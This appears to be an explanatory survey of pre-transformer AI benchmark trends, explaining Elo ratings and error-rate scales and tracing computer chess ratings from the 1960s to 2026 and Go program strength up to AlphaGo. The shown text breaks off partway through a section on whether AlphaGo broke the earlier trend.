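# Long-run performance trends on AI benchmarks before the transformer

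## What these records measure and how to read them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Estimates of the playing strength of chess programs go back to the 1960s. Shared scoring of speech recognition became established in the 1980s, and from about 2013 researchers in computer vision and language added thousands of benchmarks. Together these form the longest numerical record of progress in AI, and much of it predates large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. Nearly every system in that older record did one job, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, so each curve tracks a narrow skill. Anyone who wants to know how fast AI as a whole improved has to work out what the separate curves have in common.

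### Benchmarks and the state of the art

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared standard. The metric summarizes a system's successes and failures in one number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, extends the definition to tests that involve interaction with people, which would include a chess match against a human.

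Benchmarking began with computer buyers, who in the 1960s ran standard jobs on rival machines to see which was faster. AI researchers adopted it later, partly under pressure. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech recognition of glamour and deceit. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) recounts how benchmarking grew over the next two decades as the field's response, which at least gave funders numbers to point to. The version that spread in the 1980s, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA and data from IBM, had public training data, a set of enrolled competitors and a referee who scored their entries. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now score a change every hour. Raji and colleagues note that breakthroughs stayed rare under this system, but that small gains became easy to track.

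A good score measures only performance on that test. Raji and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many of her colleagues had competed to classify irises and mushrooms on two popular datasets without any visible effect on botany or mycology.

The state of the art is the best published result on a benchmark at a given date. A state-of-the-art series lists those records in date order. A worse result never replaces a better one, so the series can only improve or stay flat. A flat stretch is hard to interpret because the technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest in the test, or scores may have reached the highest level the test allows, which is called saturation.

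Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 such series from computer vision and language research by shape. Of these, 460 resemble steady growth, 378 rise early and then level off, and 241 stay nearly flat for a long time and then jump. All 1,079 series had at least five records spread over a year or more, which is unusual, since about half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the collection had results from fewer than three dates.

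### Deep learning, the transformer and why 2017 is the end point

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those strengths by showing the network examples and adjusting the connections to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, where each layer combines features from the layer before into more abstract ones. The idea is old, but it needed large datasets and fast graphics processors (GPUs) to work well. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Their paper *Deep Learning for AI* dates the turning point in speech recognition to between 2009 and 2012, and in image recognition to the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a deep network almost halved the error rate.

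*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design for sequences such as sentences. Large language models use this design. Earlier recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. For each position in a sentence, a transformer computes weights that determine how much to draw on every other position, a mechanism called attention. During training it can do this for all positions at once, so the work spreads well over parallel hardware. The paper's larger model set new translation records after three and a half days of training on a single machine with eight GPUs.

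The main reason to stop around 2017 is a change in what scores mean, more than a change in the speed of progress. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives two reasons for this change. First, companies trained transformers on text scraped from the internet, so an evaluator no longer knows whether a model has already seen the test or something close to it, and a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Second, one model could attempt almost any task, so evaluators began to combine many tests into a single ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. In the older records, a system usually learned from known data and was evaluated on one test.

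The change to transformers took a while to show up in benchmark results. Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of unusually large gains on language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, so it makes sense to follow several of the older series up to about then.

### Ratings from play

Where two players can meet, their results give a measure of strength without any test set. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number set so that the gap between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

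expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 per game. Counting a draw as half a point, the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After the games, the rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a favourite who does only as well as predicted gains nothing.

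FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to it. The two agree at a gap of 200 points, but at 400 the formula gives an expected score of 0.91 and the table gives 0.92. Real favourites do slightly worse than either figure. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that they scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. Long histories of computer chess involve very wide gaps, so the predictions they rely on at those gaps deserve some caution.

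The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so ratings can be compared only within the pool of players that produced them. A program rated 2,800 on a list of computers is not necessarily as strong as a person rated 2,800 on FIDE's list. Elo is also a logarithmic scale, so each additional 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. A rising straight line on an Elo chart therefore means that this ratio, measured against an opponent of fixed strength, grows exponentially.

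### Error rates and the choice of scale

Tests with right and wrong answers are usually scored by error rate, the share of test items a system gets wrong. Relative error reduction is the fall in error divided by the error before it. A fall from 20% to 10% is ten percentage points and a fall from 2% to 1% is only one, but both are relative reductions of one half, and both halve the work for someone who has to correct the output by hand.

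Error rates can mislead when they are near chance or near zero. On a test with two equally common answers, blind guessing gets half the items wrong, so an error rate of 45% is close to no skill at all. Mislabelled items can keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2% may leave nothing more for the test to measure.

The choice between points and proportions can decide what a curve looks like. Here is an invented series in which the error rate halves every two years:

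| Year | Error rate | Fall in percentage points | Relative error reduction | Logarithm (base 10) of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | – | 1.60 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | one half | 1.30 |
| 4 | 10% | 10 | one half | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5% | 5 | one half | 0.70 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 2.5 | one half | 0.40 |

Progress seems to be dying out when measured in percentage points, but it is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Neither picture is a mistake. More generally, Grace (2013) pointed out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that a series that slows down on one measure will speed up on some other.

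When Ott and colleagues compare gains across benchmarks, they divide each step by the total improvement between the first and last result. On that measure, the first step in the table makes up 53% of all progress and the last one 7%. The same series also looks a lot like their model curve for early saturation when it is plotted as accuracy. Error rates may have kept halving on some benchmarks that appear to have levelled off.

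The logarithmic scale has a weakness too, because it gives a lot of weight to very few items. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first halving in the table stands for 200 questions and the last for 25. Luck and a handful of bad labels can considerably change a difference of 25 questions.

### Jumps measured in years

Judging whether a new result broke with the past requires an estimate of what earlier trends would have produced. The research group AI Impacts measures such breaks in years. Following its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group estimates the rate of earlier progress, calculates how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new system reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals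 100 years of earlier progress but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports discontinuities of more than ten years and labels those of more than a hundred as large.

For scale, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 that were smaller or less clear-cut. The researchers looked specifically for abrupt cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how common jumps are in general.

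Estimating earlier progress involves judgement. Researchers choose which stretch of data counts as the trend and whether to treat it as linear or exponential, and these choices can determine the result when the series is short or noisy. Suppose the invented series had one more result, an error rate of 0.625% in year 10. If the trend is a halving every two years, the new result represents four years of progress in two, a jump of two years. If the trend is a straight line through the percentages, the error rate falls by an average of about 4.7 points a year, so the new gain of 1.9 points is worth only 0.4 years and leaves the field 1.6 years behind trend. AI Impacts tends to treat curves that do not bend upward as linear, so it helps to check which scale a reported jump refers to.

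### Kinds of evidence, and what keeps a series comparable

Researchers measured progress in this period in several quite different ways:

- ratings from play, in chess and Go
- distance from perfect play, in poker, where the question is how much a perfect opponent could win on average against a program's strategy
- scores against a human tester, in Atari video games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a chosen person is 100%
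- shared test sets, in speech recognition, image recognition and language understanding
- human judgement, in translation, where people rate the output alongside automatic scores
- field trials of driverless cars, first in desert races and later on public roads
- controlled re-runs, in which someone runs old and new programs on the same computer to separate better software from faster machines
- surveys that put series from many fields side by side

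A series is only comparable over time if certain things stay fixed, and in practice they often do not.

Comparisons between programs should use the same hardware, because a faster computer can improve a score without any change to the program. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs using thousands of games on standard machines. In 2008 the top rating on its list jumped by about as much as it usually rose in four years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to a faster computer that entered the tests just as a stronger program took the lead.

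The rules should be the same too, including time limits, outside data and how much tuning each entrant may do. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) treats a score as a property of the method together with the benchmark, the evaluation protocol, the tuning procedure and the resources allowed. If a published result leaves out any of the last three, it can look comparable to another result when it is not.

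The test items should also be the same. Recht et al. (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for the ImageNet image benchmark by closely following the original procedure. The accuracy of existing systems dropped by 11% to 14%, apparently because the new images were slightly harder, but systems that had gained on the old test had also gained on the new one. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports more widely that the order of systems carries over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but not their absolute scores. When a field replaces a benchmark, readers cannot join the old and new curves unless somebody has run the same systems on both.

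## Chess ratings from the 1960s to today's engines

Computer chess has one of the longest numerical records in AI. The record is easy to misread because the programs and the computers that ran them improved at the same time.

### How a classical program chooses a move

A classical chess program, or engine, chooses a move by trying possible continuations and comparing the positions they lead to. It generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each, and so on, producing a tree of possible games. The tree is far too large to follow to checkmate, so the program stops after some number of levels, where one level is one move by one side, and scores the position at the end of each branch.

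The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side has the better position. A very simple one counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Programmers added terms for king safety, pawn structure and many other features, and for decades they wrote and tuned the whole function by hand.

The program then carries the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side will choose its own best move. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has three replies to A, which lead to scores of +0.5, +0.3 and +0.8 for White. Black would choose +0.3, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply the program examines for B leads to −1.0. The program can skip Black's other replies to B, because this one already makes B worse for White than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same result as a full search to the same depth.

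A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search four levels deep has to score about 1.5 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning can cut that to about 2,450 if the program examines the best moves first. To get close to that order, engines search one level deep, then two, then three, until time runs out, and use the results of each search to sort the moves for the next.

With good ordering, each extra level multiplies the work by about six, roughly the square root of 35. This agrees with David Levy and Monty Newborn's estimate, reported by Grace, that a computer has to be six times faster to search one level deeper. If computer speed grows by a constant percentage each year, search depth grows by a constant number of levels, and ratings might rise roughly linearly. The relationship can't be quite that simple, because tests with the chess machine Belle found that extra levels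 brought smaller gains as play got stronger.

A program could also ignore unpromising moves from the start, much as people do. But computers had trouble recognising good moves in advance, and according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, programs that examined every move dominated the history of computer chess.

### From MacHack to Deep Blue

The first ratings came from small numbers of games against people. MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, began playing in human tournaments in 1967 at an ordinary amateur level. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. His rating of 2380 gave programmers a target, but he won the bet. According to Grace, the best programs had reached about 2000 by 1980.

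Special-purpose machines led the next stage. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Labs with its own chess circuits, and it earned a US master title in 1983. Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988. Some of its designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second.

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½ under standard tournament time limits. The match did not establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also cautions. By the Elo formula, scoring 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. Deep Blue won the last game, and if Kasparov had won it, the same calculation would have put him about 58 points ahead.

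Three years before that match, L. Stephen Coles proposed in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, using chess to measure how far AI as a whole was from its goals. Grace reports that Coles calculated that the best computer rating had grown by roughly 40 points a year since 1960. At that pace, each year's best program should score about 56% against the previous year's, and about 91% against the best program from ten years earlier. The figure of 40 points a year has held up well for chess programs, but chess has proved a poor measure of AI in general, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

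### The Swedish list and the jump of 2008

The evidence is much better from the mid-1980s onward. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other at tournament speed. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) uses time limits of two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for each further 20, and includes a 95% confidence interval for every rating. Grace found that the rating of the year-end leader rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. At that rate, a leader would be expected to score 57% against the leader of a year earlier and 95% against the leader of a decade earlier.

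These gains reflect both better programs and faster computers, because the association replaces the standard machines used for its list with faster ones from time to time.

The numbers are also secondhand. Grace and AI Impacts both took the yearly leaders from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts did not verify them. For *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), Our World in Data copied the values for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a video on Chess.com because it could not get them in any other format.

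The jump on the Swedish list came late in 2008, just after the association moved some of its testing to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 as the leading program. The list alone is not enough to determine how much of the jump was due to the better program.

Grace separated the effects of software and hardware by comparing the Swedish list with those of two volunteer testing groups, CCRL and CEGT. Neither group changed its hardware at that point, yet both lists also show a large jump when Deep Rybka 3 arrives, so much of the improvement came from software. The Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger, which matches the average gain for programs on the Swedish list when the hardware changed. The hardware change was therefore worth a little over two years of normal progress at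 50 points a year.

The contribution of each part of the new computer is less clear. CCRL's results suggest 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors and about 30 for the move to 64 bits, which leaves between 0 and 30 for the doubled clock speed. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. Both accounts are reasonably close to the total of 120, but they differ on how much the faster clock contributed.

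AI Impacts' four-year figure for the jump covers both causes. The group found no discontinuity of ten years or more on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. At 50 points a year, a program would need a sudden gain of more than 500 rating points to meet that threshold, enough to score over 95% against the previous leader. The list also leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on its own special hardware. The finding is good evidence against an enormous leap among programs for ordinary computers, but it has little bearing on IBM's achievement in 1997.

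By 2013 Grace could see no clear progress since the jump. Some of the rating changes in those years came from how the lists were maintained. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list dropped by around 200 points, which looks like a change of method, since the old programs were still available and had not got worse. Graham Banks of CCRL likewise attributed some late jumps on CCRL's list to experiments with how the group calculated ratings.

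Later results do not support the idea of a lasting stall. On the May blitz list from CCRL (2026), Rybka 4.1, from around 2011, is rated 3212 and Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, is rated 3792. This is a gain of about 40 points a year, although Stockfish ran on eight processors and Rybka on four.

### How long it took to pass people

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to better than any human. It counts from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 on the Swedish list in 2006, when the highest rating any person had achieved was Kasparov's 2851. The average gain over this period was 43 points a year, close to Coles's estimate. Counting instead from MacHack's amateur play in 1967 to Deep Blue's win gives 30 years.

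The start date is uncertain. AI Impacts took the rating of 800 from a chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* and could not find Moravec's source. Coles's chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, but the first program that could play a complete game seems to have been Alex Bernstein's, in 1957.

The end date depends on comparing a Swedish computer rating with a FIDE rating. The Swedish association had calibrated its list with games against people in 2000, which gives the comparison some basis, but the two rating pools could have diverged by 2006. At the usual rate of improvement, a mismatch of 100 points would move the end date by about two years. Either way, programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level.

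### AlphaZero and neural evaluation

Until 2017 the strongest engines evaluated positions with hand-written formulas. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind developed from its Go program AlphaGo, used a deep neural network instead. DeepMind gave it only the rules and trained it on games against itself. The network also estimated which moves were most promising, so AlphaZero could search more selectively. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, examined about 70 million.

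In the 100-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so it is unclear from the match how much of the lead came from AlphaZero's method.

AlphaZero's lead was also not especially large compared with ordinary progress in chess engines. In January 2020 the Stockfish developers reported that version 11, which still had no neural network, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gain and AlphaZero's lead come from games with different opponents and time limits, so they do not prove that Stockfish 11 would have won a rematch, but they suggest that conventional engine development could close a gap of that size in about three years.

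The neural evaluation remained in use. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the AlphaZero model, led the Swedish list in May 2022 with a rating of 3591, 15 points above Stockfish 13. According to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), the testers ran it on a graphics card. That makes its rating harder to compare with those of engines on ordinary processors.

In September 2020, the Stockfish developers released version 12, which used a small neural network to evaluate positions, an idea from shogi (Japanese chess). One chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This made the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor and allowed Stockfish to keep its deep alpha-beta search. Doggers put the gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo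 Points Stronger*. The developers removed the old hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1, released in 2024.

The size of the gain depends on thinking time. Computer Chess Index (2026) tested successive versions on one processor at three time controls. Each column heading below gives the starting time per player, and players also gain a little time with each move.

| Stockfish version | Released | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
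|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

The switch to neural evaluation in version 12 added 168 points in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. Deeper search in slower games probably makes up for some of the faults of a crude evaluation, and slower games also tend to produce more draws, which shrink rating gaps. Measured against the trend from version 8 to version 11, version 12 was a discontinuity of about 3.7 years of progress at the fastest speed and 1.6 years at the slowest. By this measure, the biggest change in how engines judge positions was no larger than the jump of 2008. In the slowest games, progress since version 12 has averaged about 25 points a year.

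### Ratings in 2026 and the effect of draws

The newest major version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. Pohl (2026), an independent tester, sets its rating at 3905 and measures other versions against it. Its predecessor, Stockfish 18, is more useful for comparing lists because several testers have rated it. Werner (2026), in *CEGT*, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, give further ratings for Stockfish 18. The CCRL figures come from variants of chess with shuffled starting positions.

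| List | Conditions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 8 seconds per game | 3553 |
| Werner | 10 minutes, one processor | 3612 |
| Computer Chess Index | 144 seconds per game | 3665 |
| Banks | Chess324 | 3829 |
| Pohl | 30 minutes, one processor | 3875 |
| Banks | Fischer Random | 4093 |

One engine has ratings 540 points apart on different lists. Each list is a separate pool, so the best engine has no single rating.

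Draws cause a different problem, because they limit how far apart two engines can be. If a share D of the games between them ends in draws, the better engine can score at most 1 − D/2, even when it wins every other game. The Elo formula turns that maximum score into a maximum rating gap:

| Share of draws | Best possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.5% | 338 points |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
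| 75% | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |

On CCRL's blitz list, engines rated near 2600 draw about a quarter of their games, and those at the top draw 75% to 90%. The share at the top seems to have risen over the past decade. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, forum user clumma counted 49% draws in CCRL games for Komodo 8 in 2014 and 57% for Stockfish 6 in early 2015. Because so many games at the top are drawn, an engine that almost never loses can improve a good deal and gain only a few rating points.

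Testers try to reduce draws by starting games from openings that favour one side, with each opening played twice so that both engines get the better side. In 39,000 such games with Stockfish 19, Pohl still recorded 63% draws. White won all but 41 of the remaining games. An engine's results under these conditions depend on whether it can win from the better side and draw from the worse one.

The choice of openings affects the apparent gap between engines. In March 2026 Werner listed the engine Reckless at 3612, level with Stockfish 18. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that a Stockfish version beat Reckless the next month in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) gives the score as 59–41, equivalent to a lead of 63 points. Stockfish's developers announced gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 points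 for versions 17, 18 and 19, which add up to 136, but Pohl finds a difference of 94 between versions 16 and 19.

Chess ratings may have a ceiling. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so that beyond some strength an engine can always avoid losing, and suggests a limit of about 4000. The reasoning is plausible, although nobody has proved that chess is a draw. The specific limit is much less convincing, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. CCRL's Fischer Random list already has several engines above 4000.

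Ratings work best for comparing programs within one pool over many years. A direct match between the best engines of 1985 and 2026 would be useless, since the newer one would presumably win every game, but a long chain of intermediate programs connects them. Each link adds error, as does every change of hardware or method. A drift of 50 points is small compared with the Swedish list's rise of about 1,100 points from 1985 to 2007, but it could easily hide a year of progress among today's engines.

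Engine ratings are now only very weakly connected to human ratings. Pohl now calls them "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that realistic human-scale numbers no longer exist at this level. The highest human rating ever reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If it were on the same scale as Stockfish 19's 3905, Carlsen could expect about three points from a thousand games, and a few lucky draws would change the estimate a lot. Giving the engine less time would be a more practical test. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the thinking time.

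## Go ranks and the jump of 2015 and 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat young trainee professionals. In 2015, a program beat a professional without a head start.

### Ranks and handicap stones

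Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks go up to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan.

One amateur rank should equal one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. A 3-dan player would give a 4-kyu player six stones. Professional ranks are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that each professional rank is worth a third of a stone, that a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan, and that a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones. These rough conventions put games at different handicaps on one scale.

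### Why chess methods failed

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game for Go, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. A full search four levels deep would cover about 3.9 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Even with alpha-beta pruning and perfect move ordering, each extra level would multiply the work by about 16 in Go, compared with about six in chess.

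Evaluating positions was the worse problem. A chess program can get a usable estimate by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. That may depend on a fight elsewhere on the board. The programmer Rémi Coulom notes in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that searching each local fight separately misses the global picture. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and expected Go to be harder to program.

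### About one stone a year

Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The estimate draws on three main sources of very different quality.

One is the Ing Challenge. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan sponsored a yearly computer tournament, and the winning program could then play three young human players for a further prize, which grew as the handicap shrank. The match records on computer-go.info give these results:

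| Handicap | Failed attempts | Won |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones | 1989 | 1991 |
| 15 stones | 1991, 1993, 1994 | 1995 |
| 13 stones | – | 1995 |
| 11 stones | 1996 | 1997 |
| 9 stones | 1998, 1999, 2000 | never |

That is six stones in six years, or in nine years counting to the last attempt. Progress looks uneven, with the record going from 17 stones to 13 in 1995 and not changing between 1997 and 2000. But the opponents changed from year to year. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, reported on computer-go.info that the 1995 opponents were youth champions aged 9 or 10. HandTalk beat two of the three at 15 stones and immediately did the same at 13. Weaker opponents may explain part of that jump, and with three games per attempt, the results depend a lot on luck.

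The opponents also had little chance to learn a program's habits, which made a large difference. In 1998 the 6-dan amateur Martin Müller gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won by six points, as he describes in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. Taken literally, the result puts the program at about 24 kyu, yet it won the Ing Cup a few months later. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* suggested 8 kyu for Go4++, a rival of similar standing.

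Ratings from KGS, an online Go server, are the best of the three sources because they are based on many games against many people. Grace found that Zen19, a version of the program Zen, gained close to one dan a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013. In August 2010 it became the first program to hold a 3-dan rating for at least 20 games, as the forum user yoyoma (2010) reported in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*. By March 2012 it had reached 6 dan, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. The weaknesses of these ratings are that nobody held the hardware constant and that many games were very fast, which probably favours computers.

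Experts' retrospective estimates reach furthest back, to the early 1980s, and are the least reliable. Grace used figures from Fotland and from the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that data from before programs joined KGS is poor, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. The British Go Association's figures allow a crude check. They put a 1973 program at 20 to 25 kyu, Go4++ at 8 kyu around 2000, and Zen at 6 dan in 2012. That is a gain of roughly half a stone a year up to 2000 and one a year after that, so progress over the three decades may have been less steady than the line suggests.

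### Monte Carlo tree search

From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs because the methods of the time could not use the extra speed. The solution was to replace the hand-written evaluation function with random play. A finished Go game is easy to score, so a program can play random moves from a position to the end, repeat this many times, and take the share of wins as the value of the position. Bernd Brügmann wrote a program along these lines in 1993, but few people took the idea seriously.

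Plain averaging has an obvious fault. Suppose a move wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth. Random play scores it at about 0.9, but a competent opponent would choose the tenth reply. Coulom dealt with this in 2006 by combining random games with a growing search tree. Monte Carlo tree search, as the method became known, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each point it picks the move with the best average result so far plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
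2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game out quickly from there, with random moves or simple patterns.
4. It adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the example, the tenth reply soon scores well for the opponent, so the program spends most of its remaining simulations there, and the score of the original move falls towards zero. More simulations give better play, so faster computers became useful again, and programmers could split the work over many processors.

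Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 2006 Computer Olympiad on the 9 by 9 board, and MoGo, from a French team, won on the full board in 2007. Programs' results against professionals then improved quickly. This table lists the first win that computer-go.info records at each handicap. The last column is the professional's strength minus the handicap, using the site's conversions, on a scale where 1 kyu is 0 and 1 dan is 1.

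| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | 0.2 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones | 0.8 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones | 0.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | 3.5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5.5 |

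Single games are noisy, but the gain is about five stones in three and a half years, or 1.5 a year. The gains then stopped, and the site lists no program beating a professional with a handicap of three stones or fewer until AlphaGo. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, beat Crazy Stone after giving it three stones. That October the German amateur champion Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan, beat Zen 3–1 without a handicap.

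### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, from DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks. The policy network suggests moves. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from KGS games to predict a strong human's next move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They then trained a copy to win games against older versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

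The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on whole human games failed because neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised the games. The team instead trained it on one position from each of 30 million games that the improved policy network played against itself.

In the search, the policy network's probability for a move sets the size of the bonus in step 1, so AlphaGo spends little time on the many moves no expert would consider. At each new position it gives equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of one quick playout. The policy network trained only on human moves worked better in the search than the stronger self-trained copy. The researchers presume this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

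AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs at five seconds a move. Ratings from the team's internal tournaments also include a version without the two networks:

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 processors | 1888 |
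| AlphaGo without the networks | 48 processors | 1457 |

In October 2015 the larger version beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and that May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the leading player of the time, 3–0. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play.

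AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It used one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and had no random playouts. Starting from random play, it chose each move with a tree search, then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The better network improved the search, which produced better games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. DeepMind later extended the approach to chess with AlphaZero and to Atari games with MuZero.

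### Was AlphaGo a break with the trend?

Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with roughly one amateur dan. On that conversion, single-machine AlphaGo was 4.2 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and the larger version was 5.3 stones stronger. Handicap games support the lower figure. AlphaGo won 77% of games in which Crazy Stone had four handicap stones, worth three free moves under the rules used. That win rate implies a lead of about 3.9 stones.

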